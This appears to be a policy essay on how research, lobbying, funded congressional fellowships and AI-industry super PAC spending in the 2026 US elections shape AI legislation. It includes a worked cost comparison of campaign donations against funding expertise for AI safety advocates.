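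### Mayors with research and legislators with emails

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. In a study published in 2021, the economists Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini worked with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn what studies had found. They changed their beliefs when they heard the results, and they valued large studies more than small ones. In another experiment, mayors learned about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

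The result is about what governments did, which makes it more impressive than a signature or a tweet. But a mayor can order letters without winning a vote, the letters cost little to send, and mayors learned from the research how to raise revenue, which almost all of them already wanted. A member of Congress who learns that audits catch dangerous AI models would still have to persuade colleagues, and might not want to regulate AI companies.

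Legislators may also lack information about their own voters. Daniel Bergan tested this with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. The coalition's supporters emailed a randomly chosen set of state legislators before two important votes. The emails significantly increased support for the coalition's side (Magee 2020, *Experiments in Advocacy*). *Writing Your Representatives* puts the increase at 20 percentage points, after an average of about three emails per legislator.

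Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar experiment in Michigan on a bill against school bullying. They assigned each of 148 legislators to get 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents. Calls increased support by about 12 points, but more calls didn't work better than fewer. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that the effect didn't depend on the legislator's party, gender or how competitive their district was.

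These results don't show that three emails from voters influence legislators more than a lobbyist's research does, because Bergan measured votes on a bill, while the college experiments measured tweets about a budget item. The New Hampshire result also depends on scale. Each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails came from one in every 1,000 constituents. The same share of a US House district would be about 760 people. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the result of a vote in Congress would take around 2.2 million messages, though its estimate depends on many guesses about how federal and state legislators differ.

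Sending legislators more messages about a technical clause may not help. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which the number of messages made no difference on prominent issues and made legislators less responsive on obscure ones. The paper suggests that email has made large campaigns so cheap that their size no longer shows how much people care, so legislators rely on whether they trust the source. A survey is weaker evidence than a recorded vote, but a legislator who suddenly got 500 identical emails about a revenue threshold would have good reason to suspect an organised campaign.

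### Do clients pay lobbyists for knowledge or for connections?

If lobbyists mainly supply expertise, they should stick to subjects they know. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi tested this in a 2014 study of federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2008. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had given to the politician's campaign. When a politician moved to a new committee, connected lobbyists tended to start lobbying on its subjects. A health specialist, for example, might begin lobbying on defence because a connected politician had joined the defence committee. They found some evidence that clients pay extra for specialist knowledge, but more evidence that they pay for connections.

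In another study, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen followed lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24%. The departure didn't change what they knew about policy, so the lost revenue must have been payment for the connection. The remaining 76% could reflect their expertise, their other contacts or both.

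Connections and expertise may also work best together. According to Camp and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Christian Grose and co-authors found that taking legislative staff out for a meal to lobby them made legislators more likely to support an education budget item publicly, by 12 percentage points in one measure. Lobbying staff in the capitol building didn't work. Staffers may have listened more carefully over the meal, or may have felt obliged to return the favour.

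This is awkward for an advocacy group that plans to hire good researchers and send their work to every office, because an aide who doesn't know the researchers may never open the report. *Informational Lobbying*, a review written for altruistic donors, reports 85% confidence that giving legislators information can change policy. The experiments on lobbyists don't contradict that judgement, but they suggest that information achieves little when it is sent late and to legislators chosen without regard to their views.

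Committee hearings are a more public way to inform legislators. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. They found that some kinds of witnesses provided much more analysis than others, and that partisan considerations affected whom committees invited. A chair who wants to attack an agency may not want to hear from a careful economist. An expert's invitation may therefore mean that the chair expects to like the testimony.

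As with lobbying, this means expertise mostly reaches people who want it. It can still be useful, since an engineer's testimony may help a sympathetic chair improve a weak draft, and other members' staff can use it later. But a study of who testified can't show whether the testimony changed the bill, because the chair may have invited witnesses to support a decision already made.

### Who explains AI to Congress?

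AI companies know more about their own models than anyone in Congress, and they have many ways to tell legislators what they choose to share. The heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia spoke at the first of the Senate's insight forums, alongside union and civil rights leaders. Companies also brief committees, comment on drafts and employ lobbyists. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, counted 648 organisations that reported lobbying the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023.

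OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported more than $24 million in 2024, but that covered all its lobbying, including on privacy and children's safety. Lobbying reports list the subjects a company worked on without dividing the money between them, so nobody can calculate exactly what companies spend on AI policy. Safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation also lobby, with budgets far below Meta's.

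The difference in what AI companies and safety groups know may matter more than the difference in what they spend. If a legislative aide asks what it would cost to test a model for dangerous abilities, the company that built it has the best figures and a reason to overstate them. A safety group can check the estimate only if it employs people who have done similar work. Funding that expertise is useful because it gives the legislator's office a second source to consult.

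Relying on a company for expertise could matter even more once Congress passes a law and leaves the details to an agency. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, warn that an agency short of knowledge may in effect hand its rule-making power to the industry it regulates. They also model what happens when an industry can pressure an agency with analyses, testimony or lawsuits. In the model, the strictness of the final rule is

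x = x<sub>A</sub> − β / 2α

where x<sub>A</sub> is how strict the agency wants the rule to be, β is how much it dislikes being lobbied, and α is how costly lobbying is for the industry. Suppose the agency would like a strictness of 10. If β is 6 and α is 1, the rule comes out at 7. If β is 20 or more, the agency proposes no regulation at all, and the industry gets everything it wants without having to lobby. This is a theoretical result, but it shows why low spending on lobbying doesn't prove that an industry has little influence.

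Some groups try to fill the gap in technical expertise in Congress by paying for specialist staff. TechCongress, a nonprofit, places engineers, computer scientists and other technologists with members and committees, typically for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with expertise in AI and other emerging technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The programme covers the fellow's pay, recruitment and training, so the office doesn't have to. If a placement cost $150,000 in total, ten would cost $1.5 million, a little less than OpenAI reported spending on lobbying in 2024.

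In Hall and Deardorff's terms, a fellow is between a simple and a matching grant. A fellow who knows about AI is most useful on AI bills, but the office assigns the work and may want help with broadband instead. Unlike a lobbyist, a fellow can also attend internal meetings, advise a member minutes before a mark-up and rewrite a definition after negotiations have started. Zelizer's caucus aide also had the advantage of working inside the legislature, but wasn't on loan from an outside group.

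The evidence that fellows have changed AI bills is mostly anecdotal. Former fellows and the programmes describe bills that fellows helped to write, and there is no reason to doubt that many of them did. But an office that asks for an AI specialist probably already plans to work on AI, so it might have written much the same bill without the fellow. Comparing offices that have fellows with those that don't would have the same selection problem, because fellows and offices usually choose each other. A programme could learn more by recording a bill's text before and after a fellow's advice, or by using a lottery when several similar offices want the same fellow.

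### Is funded expertise influence in disguise?

In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies, and that Open Philanthropy was paying for much of the programme. The foundation was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that it was using fellows to draw Washington's attention to catastrophic risks from future AI and away from present harms such as discrimination. Some also thought the rules the foundation's allies favoured, such as licences for advanced models, would protect leading AI companies from competition. The foundation had ties to two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic.

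A funder can influence policy without giving fellows orders, by supporting a programme that attracts people who share its worries and will bring their views to work. A member might reject a lobbyist's memo but accept the same argument from a fellow in their own office. Lobbyists also have to register and name their clients, whereas most people who read a bill will never learn who paid the aide who drafted it.

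Horizon replied that it is nonpartisan and doesn't tell fellows what to work on or which policies to support. Fellows answer to the office, which chose them and can ignore their advice. Under House ethics guidance, offices also shouldn't give fellows duties that benefit the organisation sponsoring them. If outside groups stopped paying for specialists, many offices would have to rely more on company lobbyists, so they would still be subject to outside influence.

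Companies also fund fellows. Politico reported later in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AI fellows placed in Congress by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society that has run congressional fellowships since 1973. The society said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows. Anyone who would be reassured by that statement if the funder were a foundation should be equally reassured when it is an AI company, though most critics of either arrangement probably wouldn't be.

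The charge of disguise is strongest when a member doesn't know who is paying a fellow, and programmes could largely answer it by publishing their funders, each fellow's placement and any financial ties to AI companies. Disclosure wouldn't answer Hall and Deardorff's objection to subsidies in general. In their theory, lobbyists help legislators do what they already want, so no individual legislator is corrupted, but causes with money behind them get more of Congress's limited time than equally popular causes without it. If a foundation pays for an AI specialist in the office of a member who also cares about rural hospitals, and nobody pays for a hospital specialist, the office will probably do more about AI, even if the member's voters care more about hospitals.

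## Can election spending change who makes AI law?

A specialist on loan to a congressional office can help only a legislator who wants the help. A donor whose bill faces a hostile committee chair may prefer to get someone else elected. In 2026, AI investors and AI safety groups both tried this through large super PACs. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports $79 million of spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

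### Does spending win elections?

In a typical election year, the candidate who spends more wins about nine in ten House races. This is weak evidence that spending wins elections, because donors prefer candidates who are likely to win. An incumbent in a safe seat raises money easily and would usually win without spending any of it.

The bias can also run the other way. In the 1970s, the political scientist Gary Jacobson found that challengers who spent more did better, but incumbents who spent more did worse. Incumbents raise and spend the most when they are in trouble, so the spending itself probably didn't lose them votes.

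The economist Steven Levitt dealt with part of this problem in 1994 by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' talent and background are much the same in a rematch, so they can't explain why the result changed. Levitt estimated that spending an extra $100,000, or about $250,000 in today's money, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. A challenger who came close the first time may raise more for the rematch because her chances have improved, so even this small figure may be too high for challengers.

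Experiments also find little persuasion in general elections. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman, who had earlier run the experiment on meetings for donors, combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, mostly by mail, phone or at the door. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet rarely changes that. Contact long before the election did change some minds, but the effect faded.

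Super PACs spend much of their money on advertising, which is harder to test this way. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let four political scientists randomise where and when it ran about $2 million of advertisements. Perry's support rose noticeably, but most of the gain was gone about a week later. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, whose residents are similar but see different numbers of political advertisements. They found that advertising shifted votes between 2000 and 2018, with larger effects in races for Congress and state offices than in races for president.

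These effects come from running more ads than the other side. In a close Senate race, both sides usually advertise heavily, so an extra million dollars changes the balance only slightly. Super PACs also get less for their money than candidates do, because shortly before an election broadcasters have to offer candidates their lowest rates but can charge super PACs much more.

Money should matter more in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party and voters may not have heard of any of them. Turnout is also low, so a few thousand votes can decide the result. Kalla and Broockman found signs that campaigns can persuade people in primaries, though they had far fewer experiments to draw from. The cryptocurrency industry's results in 2026 fit this pattern. Its super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and nearly two-thirds of that backed winners, according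 to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). In competitive general elections, most of their money backed losers. But the super PACs may have been better at predicting who would win primaries.

### Replacing one legislator or frightening the rest

A general election usually changes policy more than a primary does. In a 2004 study of close House elections, David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler found that a district's representative voted very differently depending on which party narrowly won. A primary in a safe seat only replaces one member of a party with another. Money is most likely to change the result in these primaries, even though they matter least for most issues. AI could be an exception, because each party is divided over how to regulate it.

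Spending against a legislator can also influence colleagues who want to avoid becoming the next target. Suppose a super PAC spends $8 million and defeats one House member. That directly changes at most one of 435 votes. If the defeat also makes 40 other members ten percentage points less likely to support a bill, the bill loses another four votes on average, at no extra cost to the super PAC.

Lee, Moretti and Butler's study gives some reason to doubt that fear works this well. Members of Congress didn't vote more moderately when they faced stronger competition at home, so elections changed policy mainly by changing who held the seat. But the study used broad voting scores, which could miss a member who changed their vote on one crypto or AI bill to avoid a $10 million advertising campaign.

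A super PAC can also lose this influence, which in theory depends on legislators believing that its unspent money could end their careers. If it attacks a legislator and she wins anyway, her colleagues learn that they can survive an attack too.

### What Fairshake achieved in 2024

Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by crypto companies and investors, became the model for this kind of election spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a huge amount of money, punishing candidates who support regulations the industry dislikes, and giving generously to allies and potential allies in both parties. Crypto super PACs spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections, and many of their advertisements didn't mention crypto.

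Fairshake's two best-known targets lost. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, according to Fortune (2025), and the crypto industry spent about $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, where its critic Sherrod Brown lost his seat. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, quotes Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, as saying that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

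Both defeats have other explanations. Porter finished a distant third, behind a Republican and Adam Schiff, a better-funded Democrat. Brown lost by less than four points while Trump won Ohio by 11, so he did much better than his party's presidential candidate. Fairshake's spending may have lost him a point or two, but nobody can tell whether he would have won without it.

Congress became friendlier to crypto the next year. In July 2025, it passed the Genius Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The Senate approved it 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour. The House also voted 294 to 134 for the Clarity Act, which would give the industry the framework it wanted for regulating crypto trading.

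In May 2024, 35% of the House Democrats who voted on a similar trading bill supported it (71 of 204). The share for the Clarity Act was 37% (78 of 212). This comparison is rough, but if Brown's defeat had frightened House Democrats into supporting crypto, the increase should have been larger.

The comparison can't rule out that fear of Fairshake played a part. By May 2024 Fairshake had already raised much of its money and attacked Porter, so some Democrats may have been worried before the first vote. By the second vote, the Trump family's crypto businesses had given Democrats a new reason to oppose the industry, and without Fairshake their support might have fallen. Republicans supplied most of the votes both times, and they had a president who wanted these bills, so they needed little pressure to support them.

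Fairshake's spending pattern doesn't help much either. In the 2026 general election, the biggest sums the industry spent supporting Democrats were about $1 million each for three House members, Janelle Bynum, Steven Horsford and Derek Tran. All three had voted for both crypto acts, and White rates their seats as safe or likely Democratic wins. The industry may have been rewarding them for their votes or helping people who already agreed with it.

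The threat of election spending had limits. In September 2026, less than two months before the election, the Senate blocked the Clarity Act despite the crypto industry's election fund, one of the largest any industry had ever assembled. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, puts the fund at about $260 million.

### How to win 92% of your races

After the 2026 election, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92%. White's slightly different count separates the races by how close they were expected to be.

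| Type of race | Fairshake's side won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| All races | 84 of 92 | 91% |

Fairshake did little better than a coin toss in the only races where money had much chance of changing the result. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

A super PAC can produce almost any success rate by supporting incumbents who are certain to be re-elected. If it lost all ten close races it entered but backed 90 of these incumbents, it could still claim to have won 90% of its races. Crypto super PACs spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats in 2026. At that price, 90 easy wins would cost $13.5 million, about a fifth of what the industry spent on the Ohio Senate race.

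Supporting candidates in safe seats may still be worth the money. A member who receives $150,000 of friendly advertising will know who paid for it and may take their call. This is a way to seek access, but it doesn't change who is in Congress.

The industry's biggest defeat was in Ohio, where Brown ran for the Senate again. Crypto groups spent $64 million supporting the Republican, Jon Husted, or opposing Brown, over 50% more than in 2024, and Brown won. Neither Ohio result shows much on its own. The industry opposed Brown both times, but he lost in 2024, a good year for Republicans, and then won in a good year for Democrats.

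White argues that legislators now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. Brown's victory shows that a candidate can survive the biggest attack the industry has ever paid for. But he was a former senator whom nearly everyone in Ohio already knew, and he could raise a lot of money himself. A first-term House member who expects a difficult election might still decide that one vote on crypto isn't worth the risk.

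### Two AI networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and set out to copy Fairshake. One of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, also worked as a spokesman for Fairshake, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had been one of Fairshake's largest donors. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. It also wanted to punish legislators who pushed for state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

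OpenAI says it has no part in this, and its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that it has never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on creating the network. It also quotes the director of the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, listing OpenAI as one of four organisations that funded his project. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check his account.

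Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, the former congressman who campaigned against preemption in the Obernolte-Trahan draft, heads its nonprofit arm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to the nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Like Leading the Future, Public First has separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans.

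The $79 million includes spending by smaller groups on both sides. About $50 million of it helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. The crypto industry spent more than twice as much, and almost three-quarters of its money helped Republicans.

By April 2026, the AI industry's groups had won nearly all the races they had entered, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026). These wins, like Fairshake's, are hard to interpret because a network that supports enough favourites will usually win.

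### The primary that Alex Bores lost

The most expensive fight over AI took place in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which covers much of Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, was a sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future had announced months earlier that it would try to stop him. Public First came to his defence. The published totals differ because they cover different groups and dates:

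- Leading the Future had spent roughly $8 million against Bores by the primary, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Stan's figure in November was more than $8.1 million.
- Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan in November.
- All the super PACs that favoured AI safety spent $19 million for him between them, compared with $8 million against him, according to Fortune (2026) in June.
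- Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million for and against him, according to Sledge's analysis of official records in late October.
- AI groups of all kinds spent roughly $20 million on the race, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* after the primary.
- Super PACs spent $27 million on the race, according to the West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. This equals Fortune's two AI figures added together, so it probably leaves out other super PACs.

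In each of these counts that separates the two sides, the AI money spent to help Bores was about twice the money spent against him. He still lost by about four points to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who got 39% of the vote.

Bores, a prominent enemy of Leading the Future, lost to Lasher, but other people also wanted Lasher to win. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen Lasher as his successor. Lasher had worked for Governor Kathy Hochul and had the support of former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. A researcher would struggle to say which of these factors produced the four-point margin.

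Levitt's estimate doesn't help here because it can't safely be applied to sums this large. If every $250,000 were worth a third of a point, Leading the Future's $8.1 million would have taken about ten points from Bores, more than twice the margin he lost by, but Public First's $15 million would have gained him 20. The effect of each dollar must shrink well before spending reaches this scale. Levitt also studied general elections, not primaries.

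The attack may have helped Bores in some ways. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how he became nationally known as Leading the Future's top target. He also attracted millions of dollars that safety groups might otherwise have spent elsewhere. Crypto in 2024 was different, because Fairshake's targets had no rival network ready to defend them. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill now has to consider the money she would attract both for and against her.

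If Leading the Future wanted a representative who would oppose AI regulation, it didn't get one. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and said after winning that he would take cues from neither side. Voters chose him over Bores, who also supported regulation and had helped write an AI law. The choice could still matter, because Bores's knowledge of the subject might have made him unusually effective in Congress, but a count of votes won't show this if Lasher votes as Bores would have.

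According to Fortune, Leading the Future wanted to show other politicians that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First wanted to show that such a person can rely on its support. There is little evidence that politicians were frightened. Three months after the primary, members of Congress were expressing more willingness to regulate AI. But a frightened legislator is more likely to quietly drop a bill than to announce a change of mind, and journalists rarely write about bills that nobody introduced.

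### November's general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but much less on the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become.

A more ordinary explanation is also possible: a network that wants friends in both parties has good reason to avoid races that could decide which party controls Congress, because helping a Republican in one of them would anger every Democrat. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Donors who want access to whoever wins spend this way.

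Its main exception was South Carolina, where Darline Graham, a Republican appointed to the Senate in July after her brother Lindsey Graham died, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, by Stan's count. White gives a lower figure, nearly $4.1 million for the primary runoff and general election together. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives $4.5 million, based on filings for the third quarter.

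The money may have hurt Graham. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website around the name, while a group supporting Democrats ran an advertisement saying that data centres were paying for her campaign. Graham had also given her opponents material by saying in a debate that the country needed to build data centres. But super PACs have to report their spending, so money from an unpopular industry gives opponents something to attack. Fairshake had less of this problem because few voters had strong feelings about crypto.

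The South Carolina result may not show that AI money failed, because almost the same thing happened to candidates with very different backers. The table lists nine general election races that White or Stan covered and that involved AI money.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for the Republican (Leading the Future) | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for the Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Democrat |
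| Maine Senate | $810,000 for the Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Democrat |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for the Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for the Republican (groups including Alliance for a Better Future) | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for the Republican in his primary (Public First) | Republican |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for the Republican in his primary (Public First) | Democrat |
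| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for the Republican in her primary (Leading the Future), then $612,000 against her (Guardrails Alliance) | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against the Republican (Public First), and $977,000 for the Democrat in his primary (You Can Push Back) | Democrat |

The Republican lost in eight of the nine races. The exception was Nebraska, where Senator Pete Ricketts beat an independent whom Fairshake had spent $13.5 million opposing. Democrats won control of both chambers, so most of the Republicans in these races would probably have struggled whoever supported them. Neither Public First's success in Colorado nor Leading the Future's failure in South Carolina is therefore good evidence of whether spending works. Public First also supported a Republican who lost in Alabama and one who won in Nebraska.

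Some of this national swing may have been about AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped Democrats in important races. If so, public opinion about AI had more influence on who makes AI law than $79 million of spending by people with a direct interest in that law. But Democrats usually gain seats under a Republican president, and voters had plenty of other reasons to be unhappy, so it is unclear how much AI contributed.

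### What the networks and Altman made of it

Leading the Future failed to protect the ally it spent the most on, and politicians who attacked the AI industry won in places where they would normally lose. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, but that is a generous reading, since Public First's network also had losing candidates. Leading the Future can point to the defeat of Bores and to many wins in safe seats, though the safe-seat wins show only that it can identify favourites.

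In October, a month before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the AI industry's spending on political campaigns was clearly not working. In a Russian translation of the interview, ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), he says that he doesn't expect political money to improve how people feel about AI, and that the industry needs to deal with the problems that worry them.

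Altman's admission is striking because OpenAI's president helped to fund Leading the Future. But Altman was mainly talking about public opinion, and a super PAC can make legislators nervous about regulating AI even if it fails to make AI popular. He also had reason to distance OpenAI from the network, because the company had begun to support stricter safety rules and its president's donations were attracting criticism.

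### Before the new Congress votes

Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one it ran against Bores. Its donors could easily give more, so legislators won't judge the threat only by how much it has left. They may care more about whether Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman still think the money is well spent.

The new Congress first meets in January 2027, so the people AI money helped elect have not yet voted in it on an AI bill. The biggest change in who makes AI law will come from the new majority. Ted Cruz, who led the Senate's attempt to ban state AI laws, will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Brett Guthrie will lose the chair of House Energy and Commerce, so Democrats will decide which AI bills those committees take up.

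Researchers will then be able to look for effects of the spending, though the selection problem will remain. They could check whether members from close seats became less willing to sponsor AI bills after June 2026. Such a change among members who received no money and faced no attack would be the best sign that the campaign against Bores had frightened them.

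## When should an AI safety advocate fund campaigns, and when expertise?

Suppose a group of AI safety advocates has $1 million and wants Congress to pass a good AI law. It could give small direct contributions to members of the committees that will write the law. It could back a promising candidate early in a primary for an open seat, where no incumbent is running. It could give the money to a super PAC, or it could pay for expertise such as research, draft text and specialist staff.

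No study compares these four options, so the advocates have to rely partly on guesses. If they write the guesses down as a short calculation, they can at least see which ones decide the answer.

### The value of each option

Imagine scoring the law that Congress ends up with from 0 to 100, where 0 means no law and 100 means everything the advocates want. The value of a donation is the number of points it adds on average. For money that helps a candidate:

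value = change in the chance of winning × difference the winner makes to the law

The value of helping a candidate win depends on how they differ from whoever would otherwise hold the seat. If the rival would support the same bill and work just as hard on it, the donation doesn't help the bill, even if it decides the election.

Expertise has to get through three steps:

value = chance of reaching someone with power over the text × chance that they use it × improvement if they do

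Contributions to sitting committee members rarely decide who holds the seat, so most of their value comes from access. Access raises the first probability in the formula for expertise, which is the chance of reaching the right person. For example, contributing might raise a group's chance from 50% to 60%.

Contributions and expertise can therefore be complements, each making the other more valuable. If a group's material would improve the law twice as much, a ten-percentage-point increase in its chance of access is worth twice as much too. If the group has nothing useful to say, that increase is worth nothing. But more access adds little once a group can already reach the people it needs, perhaps because a specialist it helped to fund works in the committee chair's office.

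When deciding whether to fund a super PAC, advocates should also count its effect on other legislators, who may become more or less willing to regulate AI after watching the race.

### What it costs to change a primary

Eric Neyman, who was organising a working group to rank political donations, published an unusually detailed estimate on the day Alex Bores announced his campaign for Congress. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, reasoned in four steps:

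1. Bores had about a 1.6% chance of losing the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. Winning an extra vote would cost about $300, so $300,000 would win 1,000 votes and raise his chance of victory by 1.6 percentage points. That is about $190,000 per point.
3. Early money counts double, because unions and politicians prefer to endorse candidates who look strong. This cuts the cost to about $95,000 per point.
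4. A large total might provoke the AI industry's super PAC to spend more against Bores, making donations about 10% less effective. This raises the cost to about $105,000.

Dickens (2025) rebuilt Neyman's calculation in *Epistemic Spot Check*, using ranges for most of the inputs. The middle half of the results ran from $36,000 to $380,000 per point. The cost of winning a vote affected the results most. Neyman had based that cost mainly on figures that experts mention casually, then tripled it for New York.

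Later donations were worth much less. Two months before the primary, Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) estimated that $3,500 would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. Each point therefore cost somewhat under $350,000, about three times as much as earlier. Donations could no longer help Bores look strong to potential endorsers, and outside groups were already spending heavily on the race.

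### A worked budget

The example below assumes that early contributions cost $200,000 per percentage point. This is nearly twice Neyman's figure because the last dollars of a $1 million budget will probably achieve less than the first. It also assumes that a dedicated supporter of AI safety would improve the law by four points compared with the rival. For super PACs, it uses Neyman's guess that their spending is about a quarter as effective as early contributions, and leaves out any effect on other legislators.

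The estimate for expertise assumes a 50% chance of reaching someone with power over the text. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, just over four in ten offices offered ordinary constituents a meeting, and experts might do slightly better. The other two inputs, a 20% chance that the advice is used and a three-point improvement if it is, are guesses with little evidence.

In the mixed option, the group takes $100,000 from expertise and gives $10,000 to each of ten committee members. This raises its chance of reaching the right person to 60%, a gain similar to donors' gain in the experiment. The $900,000 left for expertise achieves 90% as much as the full budget would.

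| Use of $1 million | Calculation | Points added to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to committee members, with no expertise to offer | 60% × 20% × 0 | 0 |
| Super PAC spending in a primary | 1.25% × 4 | 0.05 |
| Early contributions in a primary | 5% × 4 | 0.20 |
| Expertise | 50% × 20% × 3 | 0.30 |
| Mostly expertise, with $100,000 in contributions to committee members | 90% × 60% × 20% × 3 | 0.32 |

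The zero in the first row is slightly too low, since a contribution might make a friendly member work harder on the bill. Even the best option adds only about a third of a point out of 100, which is plausible for $1 million spent on a law that many richer groups also want to influence.

The mixed option's advantage is small. It would disappear if the contributions made legislators trust the group's research a little less, lowering the chance that they used it from 20% to 18.5%. A group that already had a 90% chance of reaching the right person couldn't gain by contributing, even if the money guaranteed a meeting, because giving up $100,000 worth of expertise would cancel the benefit.

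### Inputs that reverse the answer

Early contributions break even with expertise if $1 million raises the candidate's chance of winning by 7.5 percentage points instead of five, or about $133,000 per percentage point. They also break even if the cost stays at $200,000 per percentage point and the winner improves the law by six points instead of four. The table changes one input at a time.

| Changed input | Early contributions | Expertise | Better option |
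|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | Expertise |
| A percentage point costs $105,000 (Neyman's estimate) | 0.38 | 0.30 | Contributions |
| A percentage point costs $380,000 (the top of Dickens's range) | 0.11 | 0.30 | Expertise |
| The winner improves the law by 8 points | 0.40 | 0.30 | Contributions |
| The rival has similar views, so the winner improves it by 1 point | 0.05 | 0.30 | Expertise |
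| A hostile chair cuts the chance of use to 5% | 0.20 | 0.08 | Contributions |
| A bill's sponsors ask for suggestions, raising it to 40% | 0.20 | 0.60 | Expertise |

Advocates who like a candidate can easily overlook the rival's views. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. After winning, Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026). If electing Bores instead of Lasher would have improved the law by only one point, $1 million in campaign money would have had to raise Bores's chance of winning by 30 percentage points to match the effect of spending it on expertise.

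That may undervalue Bores, who understood AI bills unusually well and would have made them a priority. Neyman also estimated that if Bores won, he would have a 4% chance of later becoming a senator and a 4% chance of getting a cabinet-level job. Anyone who expects a candidate to rise that far should use a larger number for the difference the winner makes.

### A hundred years of fellowships

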